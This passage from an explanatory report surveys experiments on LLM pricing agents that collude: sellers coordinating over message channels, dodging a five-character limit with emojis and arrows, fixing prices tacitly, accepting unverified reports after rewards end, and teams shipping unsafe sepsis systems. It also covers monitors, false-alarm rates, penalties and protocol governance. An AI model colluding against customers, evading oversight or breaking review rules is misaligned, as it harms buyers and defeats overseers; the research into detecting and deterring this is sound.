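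A language model classified 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive. About a fifth of these, less than 3% of all emails, concerned collusion. Li and colleagues counted proposals whether or not anyone acted on them and had no comparison group without email, so the study does not show how much the messages raised prices. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers' agents with a channel agreed to fix prices from the start, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

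### An auction with and without messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, the same limits as in the bicycle sale. In every round, each agent could name a price for one lot. Software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least the asking price.

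All the agents in the main experiment ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is much weaker than today's. Agrawal and colleagues instructed the sellers to maximize profit and did not suggest colluding. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others, and in ten more, sellers could not send messages. The researchers then added an overseer, pressure for profit, or both to markets where sellers could send messages.

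| Condition | Average price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 | $450 |

Sellers used the messages to coordinate. One suggested in the first round, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". A second model, which scored each seller's reasoning without seeing the messages, found more signs of coordination when sellers could message each other. Their asking prices also moved closer together over time.

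The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain. The averages differ by $2.81, but their intervals overlap. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price from $80 to $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two limits, so an average of $90.52 is not by itself evidence of collusion. The sessions without messages are the better benchmark.

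Sellers who could talk also earned less on average, although those intervals overlap too. They asked higher prices and made fewer sales. Dividing total profits by average profit per sale suggests roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If this estimate is right, the lost sales did more damage than the higher prices, because each missed sale wasted a $20 surplus.

The overseer read every message, and the sellers knew it. Their prompt warned that they could lose their trading license for colluding. If the overseer found blatant collusion, it limited all sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with arrows, emojis or the word "wait". The average price fell to about the level of the sessions without messages. But the warning and the message limit were used together, so it is unclear which of them lowered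 the price.

Pressure for profit had a much larger effect. In a note, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed sales and would decommission any agent without healthy margins. Prices rose by almost $6, about twice the difference between the markets with and without messages. The overseer had no noticeable effect. The increase may not have been collusion, because an agent judged by its average price has a reason to refuse cheap sales whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may have become reluctant to lower their prices. They did not test pressure without messages, which could have settled the question.

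### High prices without a word

Sellers can also collude tacitly, keeping prices high by watching and reacting to one another without exchanging messages. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices, records how profitable each is in each situation, and gradually settles on the best ones. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one undercut the other, the other punished it by cutting its own price for a while, and then both returned to the high price. Some researchers later attributed such results to programs having tried too few alternatives, so there is still disagreement about how often Q-learning produces real collusion.

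There is also evidence from a real market. In German towns where two or three gas stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. These algorithms were not language models, and they had no channel for messages.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in language models. Pairs of GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices, saw the results and wrote notes to themselves. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. How far above depended on the wording of their instructions. One prompt emphasized long-run profit, and another pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes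 that both prompts led to high prices in this experiment, but the first sometimes pushed them above even the monopoly price, the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit. The agents given the first prompt already knew that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt added no new information, but it may have drawn agents' attention to competing.

Fish and colleagues also found that worries about price wars contributed to the high prices. Firms could unintentionally strengthen such habits by tuning their prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers automatically revised agents' prompts to increase profit. The agents' prices became more stable, and the collusive behavior carried over to markets the prompts had not been tuned for.

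### More sellers and different algorithms

Keppo and colleagues tested how well tacit collusion holds up outside a market of two identical agents. Their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers that took future profit into account settled 22% above the competitive price in all ten runs. Markets with four sellers took almost three times as long to settle as markets with two, and markets with five never settled.

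They measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. Calculating it separately for each market from the same demand formula gives less reassuring results, because prices in markets with more than two sellers are then higher relative to the competitive price.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller benchmark | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Above that price |
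|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Collusion weakened as the market grew from three sellers to five, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive price. The figure for five sellers may be too low, because it averages only the lowest price in the last round of each run.

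Differences between two sellers also helped customers. When one agent considered only the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one had no access to the other's past prices, they were 7% above. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented prices from settling at all. The language model kept trying to encourage stable prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. Final prices were 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning.

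A difference in model size had little effect. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion reached prices 21% above the competitive level, although they took longer than two models of the same size. Differences between sellers also reduced collusion less with GPT-5-mini, a newer and more capable OpenAI model. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. Making one impatient lowered this to 36%, and hiding price data from one lowered it to 42%. In these tests the differences weakened collusion but did not end it, although Keppo and colleagues describe collusion between AI agents as fragile.

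### Whether mixing developers helps

Agents from different developers might find it harder to predict each other's prices, which would make a mixed market more competitive. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times and scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

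| Models in the market | Profit score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

A low profit score does not always mean that sellers are competing. The four GPT sellers scored low because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, which left both sellers and customers worse off.

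Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and markets with a single model 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before Gemini and Claude largely stopped adjusting them. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher, so adding Gemini to a market of DeepSeek sellers made customers worse off. An earlier study that Lee cites also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

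The market with one model from each developer was the exception. Its average price was close to the competitive level, and half of its runs ended there. This result is tentative because it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only one of Lee's two tests, and a GPT model that never settled on a price may have caused part of it. Newer models could also behave quite differently.

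How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as who developed the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where even a slightly lower price wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high. When agents saw only a summary of their own profits, and set a range of likely prices for many rounds at a time, prices moved towards the competitive level. When the two kinds competed, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

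Mixing models from different developers is therefore not a dependable safeguard, and a common channel could weaken whatever protection it gives. If two models price competitively because neither can interpret the other's price changes, a message naming $95 solves that problem. Agrawal and colleagues tested one mixed market with messages, using three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. The average price was $89.37, between $91.44 in an all-GPT market and $88.63 in an all-Claude one, and all three intervals overlapped. The mixed group had the highest average profit, at $638, so models from different companies could evidently still make money together when they exchanged messages. The experiment had no mixed market without messages, however, so it cannot show how much the channel contributed.

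### High prices that nobody enforces

It is not possible to tell from prices alone whether sellers would punish a rival for undercutting them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a simulated market mid-run. They forced a seller to undercut for one round in one copy and changed nothing in the other. Comparing the copies showed how the rival reacted to the cut.

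Even a rival that maximizes only today's profit will lower its price after losing customers to a competitor's price cut, by about 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut in this game. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a stronger response as evidence of punishment. They found it in Q-learning programs playing the game that Calvano and colleagues had used. The programs cut their price by 1.3 times as much as the cheating seller had, and that seller lost money.

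Of nine language-model pricing agents given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 passed. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Most of the others seem to have priced high for simpler reasons. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a seller's strategy, six of seven results changed, apparently because the agents had fixed on particular numbers. Several agents also wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

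In a related trading game, small Qwen agents could send one message per round. About four out of five messages proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish cheating, and no agent responded when cheating occurred. This fits the theory that talk helps agents name a plan without giving them a reason to stick to it. However, Tran and Yu audited only one leading commercial model, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort in the pricing game, and they could have missed a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating.

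Customers pay too much whether or not sellers would punish a rival's price cut, but the remedy depends on whether they would. If nobody would punish it, a single seller can profit by trying lower prices, and its rivals may have to follow. That seller would lose money if its rivals did punish the cut. Agents can also learn to enforce high prices by accident. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match each cut. When they paired it with a copy of itself, the two kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

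### Collusion after its reward has gone

An authority that finds collusion might remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both remedies in a game where two agents reviewed each other's reports on computer code. The rules allowed an agent to accept a report only after seeing the complete log behind it, but messages were limited to 200 characters, so the log never fit. Accepting usually earned a reward anyway. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

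Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had ended. Both agents still accepted in 56% of later rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behavior in every case. Pairs that had never received rewards did not collude.

Replacing one agent with a newcomer worked only when the reward had stopped. The newcomer then followed the rule, although its partner often kept breaking it. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned within five rounds, as it did in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer. Q-learning programs, by contrast, tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

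Agents in this game broke a rule they could not follow, which is different from overcharging customers. Cahyono tried to run the test in two simulated markets, but new agents there had no competitive habit to return to, so the trials could not separate lasting collusion from an ordinary tendency to price high. When Cahyono removed the character limit and the full logs could get through, the agents almost always rejected faulty work. Agents can therefore learn to ignore a channel's rules when its message format has too little room for the evidence those rules require.

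### How much a channel would add

A channel might add little in a market with two or three sellers who can see each other's prices, because agents often reach high prices there without one. It could matter more where tacit collusion is weak, such as in markets with many sellers, hidden discounts or complicated products. With a channel, an agent can propose a price to ten shops at once, or suggest dividing up customers whose orders differ too much for a single price. The evidence on this is thin. Agrawal and colleagues compared markets with and without messages, but they used a single older model and ran ten sessions of each kind, and the intervals around the average prices overlapped. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which sellers who could talk settled on significantly higher prices.

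The risk of collusion also depends on what the channel carries. Private messages between sellers mainly help them agree, a public record of individual offers helps them catch anyone who breaks the agreement, and automatic penalties could make a secret agreement binding. Buyers and sellers can negotiate without any of these links between competing sellers, so an operator could block negotiations between registered sellers of the same goods and show each buyer's offers only to the seller concerned. These measures would be imperfect, because shops have honest reasons to trade with each other, such as when one runs out of a part, and a shop's agent can still pose as a customer to learn a rival's prices.

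## Monitoring and penalties tested on agents

Rival sellers can collude even if an operator blocks messages between them, so the operator also needs a way to detect collusion and make it unprofitable. Enforcement has five parts: a record of what agents did, a detector that searches the record, a rule that defines a violation, a penalty, and an appeal for principals who think the penalty is wrong. Researchers have tested the first four on AI agents in simulations, but none of their experiments included an appeal.

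### A record that agents can check

Agents can use a record to check what others tell them. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had to schedule meetings. Several dishonest agents kept announcing that one participant was unavailable all week, and the others came to believe it in 8 of 40 cases (20%). When every agent was shown a record of the participant's real availability that nobody could alter, belief in the false claim fell to 0 of 40, although the dishonest agents sent about as many false messages as before.

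The researchers had ensured that the record in this test was true. Most claims in a negotiation, such as a seller saying there is another buyer, are harder to verify than a calendar.

### Reading a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor. Agents in a simulated software team divided tasks among themselves, and each earned points that depended on everyone's choices. Some agents had a private channel and instructions to maximize their own group's points. In half the runs, the monitor read the private messages and reported any coordination on a board the whole team could see. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, GPT-5.4-Mini.

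To measure the colluders' advantage, the researchers calculated how many points each agent missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. The advantage is the average number of points outsiders missed minus the average colluders missed. Over 40 paired runs, auditing cut it from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the audit very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The monitor imposed no penalty, so exposure alone seems to have caused most of the reduction.

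The monitor's instructions were to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not the agreement affected anyone else. It would therefore have flagged two honest agents trying to avoid duplicate work. Every run included agents with instructions to collude, so the test could not measure how often the monitor would flag innocent ones.

Messages can also be a poor guide to what agents do. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents on 19 models a private channel but no instruction to collude. The advantage of the agents with the channel rose for 11 models, about as many as chance would produce. A second model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the rating rose by a point or more for only two models. With instructions to collude, each measure rose for 15 models, but higher ratings were still not associated with larger advantages.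 Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions. An overseer who reads only the messages would therefore accuse some agents that gained nothing and miss some that gained an advantage.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million negotiations are collusive, a monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

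| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collusive** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Honest** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct, because 1% of the honest negotiations far outnumber the collusive ones. If every flag led to an automatic fine, the operator would fine honest parties in 9,990 negotiations.

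Catching more of the collusion barely increases the share of flags that are correct. Even if a monitor found all 1,000 cases, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest negotiations.

A second check is more practical. If another test with the same error rates examined only the flagged negotiations, it would confirm 810 collusive ones and about 100 honest ones, so 89% of the confirmed cases would be collusive. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model would probably misread many of the same conversations, so the second check should use other evidence, such as later prices. People could also review the flags, which would take about 2,700 hours at 15 minutes each.

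### Published rules with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested a complete system of rules and penalties. The agents ran two firms that made the same two products, and decided every round how much of each to produce. The more the firms produced in total, the lower the price. The agents could not send each other messages, but they could collude by leaving one product to each firm.

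The market was modeled on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, and its two firms can earn more by dividing it than by competing. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, its price is 100 − *Q*/2 dollars. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each has a different cheaper product. When they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for $63.33. If each makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units and customers pay $70 for each. Its profit per round rises from $1,444 to $1,800.

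Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each market had moved towards this outcome. *Specialization* is the spread of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output per product. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. For each measure, the researchers calculated the excess over the competitive level as a fraction of that level. In the example, complete division raises specialization from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 2.67, and concentration from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86. The two excesses determine the collusion tier.

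| Tier | Excess specialization | Excess concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | 0 or less | and 0 or less |
| 1, mild | above 0 | or above 0 |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 | or above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | above 0.75 | or above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 | or above 0.80 |

A market can also reach tier 3 or 4 when both values are somewhat lower but still high. The tiers describe how the firms divided the market, not whether they intended to collude or how much customers paid.

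The researchers compared three conditions. In one, agents had no rules beyond maximizing profit. In another, their prompt banned coordinating output, dividing up products and holding back production. The prompt said that somebody might be monitoring their decisions but set no penalty.

In the third condition, a program enforced published rules:

1. After each round, it compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds for specialization and concentration. It also looked for sudden changes in the same direction and for output that stayed suspiciously similar.
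2. The first violation brought a warning, which cost nothing.
3. If the pattern continued, the firm paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round. Further violations raised the fine to 75% and then 100%.
4. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension, during which the firm produced nothing for several rounds.
5. Two clean rounds in a row earned a credit, which a firm could use to lower its fine by one level.

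Before each decision, each firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The program logged every action with the rule and evidence behind it, and could only add to the log.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

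Each condition had 90 runs, so penalties cut the number of severe cases from 45 to 5. The average tier fell in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with itself. The written ban made no reliable difference. It lowered the average tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

The agents did not always obey the rules after reading them. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. No run in any condition reached tier 0.

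The fines were large compared with the gains. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if

*p* × *S* ≥ *C* − *N*,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its cost, and *C* − *N* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, colluding earns an extra $356 per round and the lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630. That fine is enough if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. The highest fine, $1,800, needs a chance of only 20%. The same schedule would do less to deter the two bicycle shops from the previous section, which gained $6,000 a month by colluding. A 35% fine on their $10,000 profit would be $3,500, too little even if detection were certain.

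The experiment probably overstates what such rules would do for customers. The detector and the tiers measure nearly the same things, so a firm could improve its tier by making a little more of its second product without competing much harder. Average profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of this, so the fall does not measure how much customers saved. The notices also told firms to diversify, so some of the effect may come from this repeated advice rather than the fines. A version with the notices but no fines would have separated the two. The researchers also tuned the penalties on trial runs, whereas the ban was a single fixed text.

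### Three remedies for high prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, from September 2026, compares a warning, a penalty and an extra competitor. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, with seven runs per condition. The experiment used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, one about long-run profit and one about lower prices. The table shows prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

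| Remedy | Profit prompt | Lower-price prompt | Runs above the competitive price (profit prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages worked like the expected cost of a lawsuit. A program kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged and multiplied it by a chance of detection that rose with the market price. It subtracted the result from the seller's profit. Nobody told the agents about the formula, and their notes contain no clear sign that they noticed a regulator. They saw only that high prices had become less profitable. By the end, the damages took less than 5% of profits under the profit prompt, because prices had come down.

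The extra seller had the strongest effect, even though it only chose random prices around the old competitive level. However, adding a competitor to any market would produce part of this effect, and the two agents' prices ended up below even the new competitive level. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it is based on seven runs and one model. Setting the damages also requires knowing the competitive price, which the experimenter could calculate but a real regulator would have to estimate.

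Other penalties have done much less. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acted as a warden and set fines for two sellers running on a small DeepSeek model. The sellers' profit score, on a similar scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The fines were usually only a few percent of profit. When the sellers were told to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 and they earned less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. The paper argues that firms should have to show how an agent behaves in realistic markets before they may use it to set prices.

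Cahyono tried penalties on pairs of agents that were already accepting each other's reports without the evidence the rules required. The penalty for each violation was 10 points, just enough to cancel the reward for a correct acceptance. Without an explanation, the penalty made no significant difference. GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 66% of rounds, DeepSeek pairs in 100% and Gemini pairs in 98%. With a message naming the violation, the rates were 19%, 82% and 86%, and the drop was clear only for GPT-6-Luna. These agents had four rounds to react, whereas the pricing agents had 300 to discover that high prices were no longer profitable. An operator that wants quick results should therefore tell agents what the penalty is for.

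A penalty also has to outweigh whatever else is at stake for an agent. The overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' metal auction made no noticeable difference once management threatened to shut down sellers with poor margins.

### Informers and market design

Competition authorities have fought human cartels for more than a century. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys which of the authorities' methods might work on agents. The survey is conceptual, so most of its proposals still need testing.

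One method is leniency, under which the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN, which had revealed it, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. On a negotiating channel, the first agent to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs could escape penalties, and later informers could have theirs reduced.

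Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee to protect sellers that cut prices. If one bicycle shop undercut the other, the operator would cover the first shop's losses while the other retaliated. Each shop could then undercut safely and would expect the other to do so. In theory, the cartel would collapse and the operator would never have to pay.

Agents could abuse these schemes by filing false reports against competitors, or by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Leniency also depends on the informer knowing it has done something wrong, and two pricing agents that drifted to $95 by watching each other have no agreement to confess to.

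Other methods make collusion harder in the first place. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others before they can react, whereas in an open auction they would see the lower bid at once. When the Commission found container shipping lines signaling future price increases through public announcements, it had them stop the announcements but imposed no fines. A channel could similarly delay or combine the market data it publishes. It could also hide agents' names from one another, but then buyers would not know which sellers had a good record.

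### Who answers for a violation

The same message can be useful planning or illegal collusion. "You take the north side and I'll take the south" is sensible when two delivery agents work for one company, but it divides the market when they work for competing shops. A detector needs to know whom the agents work for and who would be harmed, and neither fact is in the message. Idowu and colleagues add that agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and that in new markets nobody may know what normal competition looks like. If penalties are too broad, agents may avoid cooperation that would benefit everyone.

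It can be hard to tell who is at fault for high prices, which may result from the model, the principal's instructions, the rival's behavior or a combination of these. Penalties on an agent are also easy to escape, because a developer can change a model slightly and release it under a new name, and an operator can delete an agent and start a fresh copy. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question when a modified agent becomes a new one. Fining the principal avoids much of this difficulty, because a shop that has put down a deposit in its own name loses the money whichever agent it uses next. But this can be unfair to a principal who gave honest instructions to an agent that learned to collude by itself.

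Somebody must also be responsible for noticing problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than a single agent. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

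With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a team of agents made up of a manager and eight programmers produced systems that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than systems built by an agent working alone. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Team members mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than agents working alone to test the whole system, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients. These differences in behavior statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

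Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, though not equally well for every model. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals worked most reliably. The lead helped mainly because somebody now tested the system and fixed what was wrong, while the statement seems to have made the agents more cautious in general.

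In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and these behaviors explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. All the agents on a team also shared a goal, unlike a buyer and a seller, so the result is more relevant to the people and programs that run a channel than to the agents negotiating on it. If the operator, the developers and the principals can all see a suspicious pattern, each may assume that another will deal with it. A standard should therefore name one party that must investigate flags and has the power to stop a deal.

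### Appeals

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a firm could end its penalties by changing its behavior, but it had no way to argue that a penalty was wrong. An honest firm might need to, because relief from a fine required a market concentration of no more than 0.65. In the example, where costs are $40 and $50, honest competition gives a concentration of 0.54. If the costs were $40 and $60, honest competition would leave each firm with 80% of the sales of its cheaper product and concentration would be 0.68, so neither firm would qualify for relief.

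An appeal would let such a firm show its costs to someone who can set the threshold aside. The log already links each fine to a rule and to the evidence, which is much of what a reviewer needs. The operator could hold fines in escrow until the appeal deadline passes and return the money if the firm wins. Sales lost during a suspension are harder to give back, so suspensions should require stronger evidence. The program in the experiment rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

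## Who would set the standard and enforce it

No one yet has the authority to hear appeals about bargaining between agents. The organizations that write agent protocols control little beyond the format of messages. Developers decide how their own agents behave, and competition authorities can pursue cartels but don't design the systems cartels might use. Setting up a standard channel would require combining these powers or creating new ones.

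### Who controls A2A

On June 23, 2025, Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Google said the move would keep the protocol "vendor-agnostic and community-driven". In August 2026, A2A moved to the Linux Foundation's newer Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

A steering committee makes A2A's technical decisions. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, eight companies each appoint one member: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. The committee votes when it cannot reach consensus. Half the members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can carry a vote if only four attend. Anthropic, OpenAI and consumer groups had no seats. A permanent arrangement was due in December 2026, 18 months after the project began,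 unless the committee chose another date.

This committee could make a bargaining format an official part of A2A. A2A Protocol's *extension and binding governance* requires developers to publish an experimental extension, show that others have adopted it or are interested, and name people who will maintain it before the committee votes. Trying a format before approving it is sensible, but a bargaining format would also need a review of its effect on prices, and the committee's members are mostly engineers and software architects. There is no sign that a bargaining format is coming soon. The roadmap in Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) covers interoperability, registries, testing and security.

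The Agentic AI Foundation sits above the individual projects and decides which new ones to admit. Axios lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its key backers. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a governing board and a technical committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. The foundation's *Members* page lists a Platinum seat at $350,000 and shows all eight as taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect representatives to shared board seats. Silver membership starts at $5,000 for the smallest firms, on top of Linux Foundation membership. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free but have no vote. The foundation had 305 members by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

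The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who will keep supporting it together only if none of them controls the protocol. A post reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Joins the Linux Foundation's New Agentic AI Foundation* calls the foundation "smoke and mirrors" because nothing forces its members to share anything substantial. This is too harsh on A2A, whose open-source license lets anyone copy and change it, but an open format doesn't oblige any company to answer the agents that use it.

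*Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) makes the more useful criticism that technology companies can lock in users by hoarding data about them, and that open protocols prevent this only if the companies also give access to the data. An article from O'Reilly models the proposal on open banking, in which banks must give authorized firms access to a customer's account if the customer agrees. It also calls for portable memory, so that people can take what an agent has learned about them to another service. Portable memory would matter a great deal in bargaining, because a buyer whose agent has spent two years learning their tastes will hesitate to switch developers, even if the old and new agents both use A2A.

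Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska, who runs a company that sells car-buying agents, says a dealer who gives written prices to human shoppers should need a good reason to withhold them from an authorized agent. Even Shefska, who would profit from such a duty, doesn't want the law to make every business negotiate with every agent. Shefska also mentions that Sierra and Meta have announced a Personal Agent Protocol for recognizing authorized agents. If large sellers adopt it, the companies behind it could have more say than A2A's committee over who gets to bargain.

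### Other standards bodies

Ecma International has gone furthest in formal standardization. It has announced its approval of NLIP and related standards, including one for carrying NLIP messages over ordinary web connections. Its *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) covers communication between agents, or between an agent and a person, but leaves bargaining rules to whoever uses it.

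The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, is still deciding what its role in agent communication should be. At a meeting in Vienna on July 23, 2026, engineers discussed whether to form a working group on the subject. The draft minutes, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), record non-binding shows of hands.

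| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People wanted a group but not the one proposed, and far more were ready to write a standard than to build anything with it. The proposers wanted a "session" layer to track long conversations between several agents. One participant asked why the A2A and MCP communities, which already handle sessions, would rebuild their systems on top of a new layer. Another pointed out that the next version of MCP was removing its sessions. The organizers took the discussion of scope back to a mailing list. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page had still listed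 the group as unchartered at the start of July.

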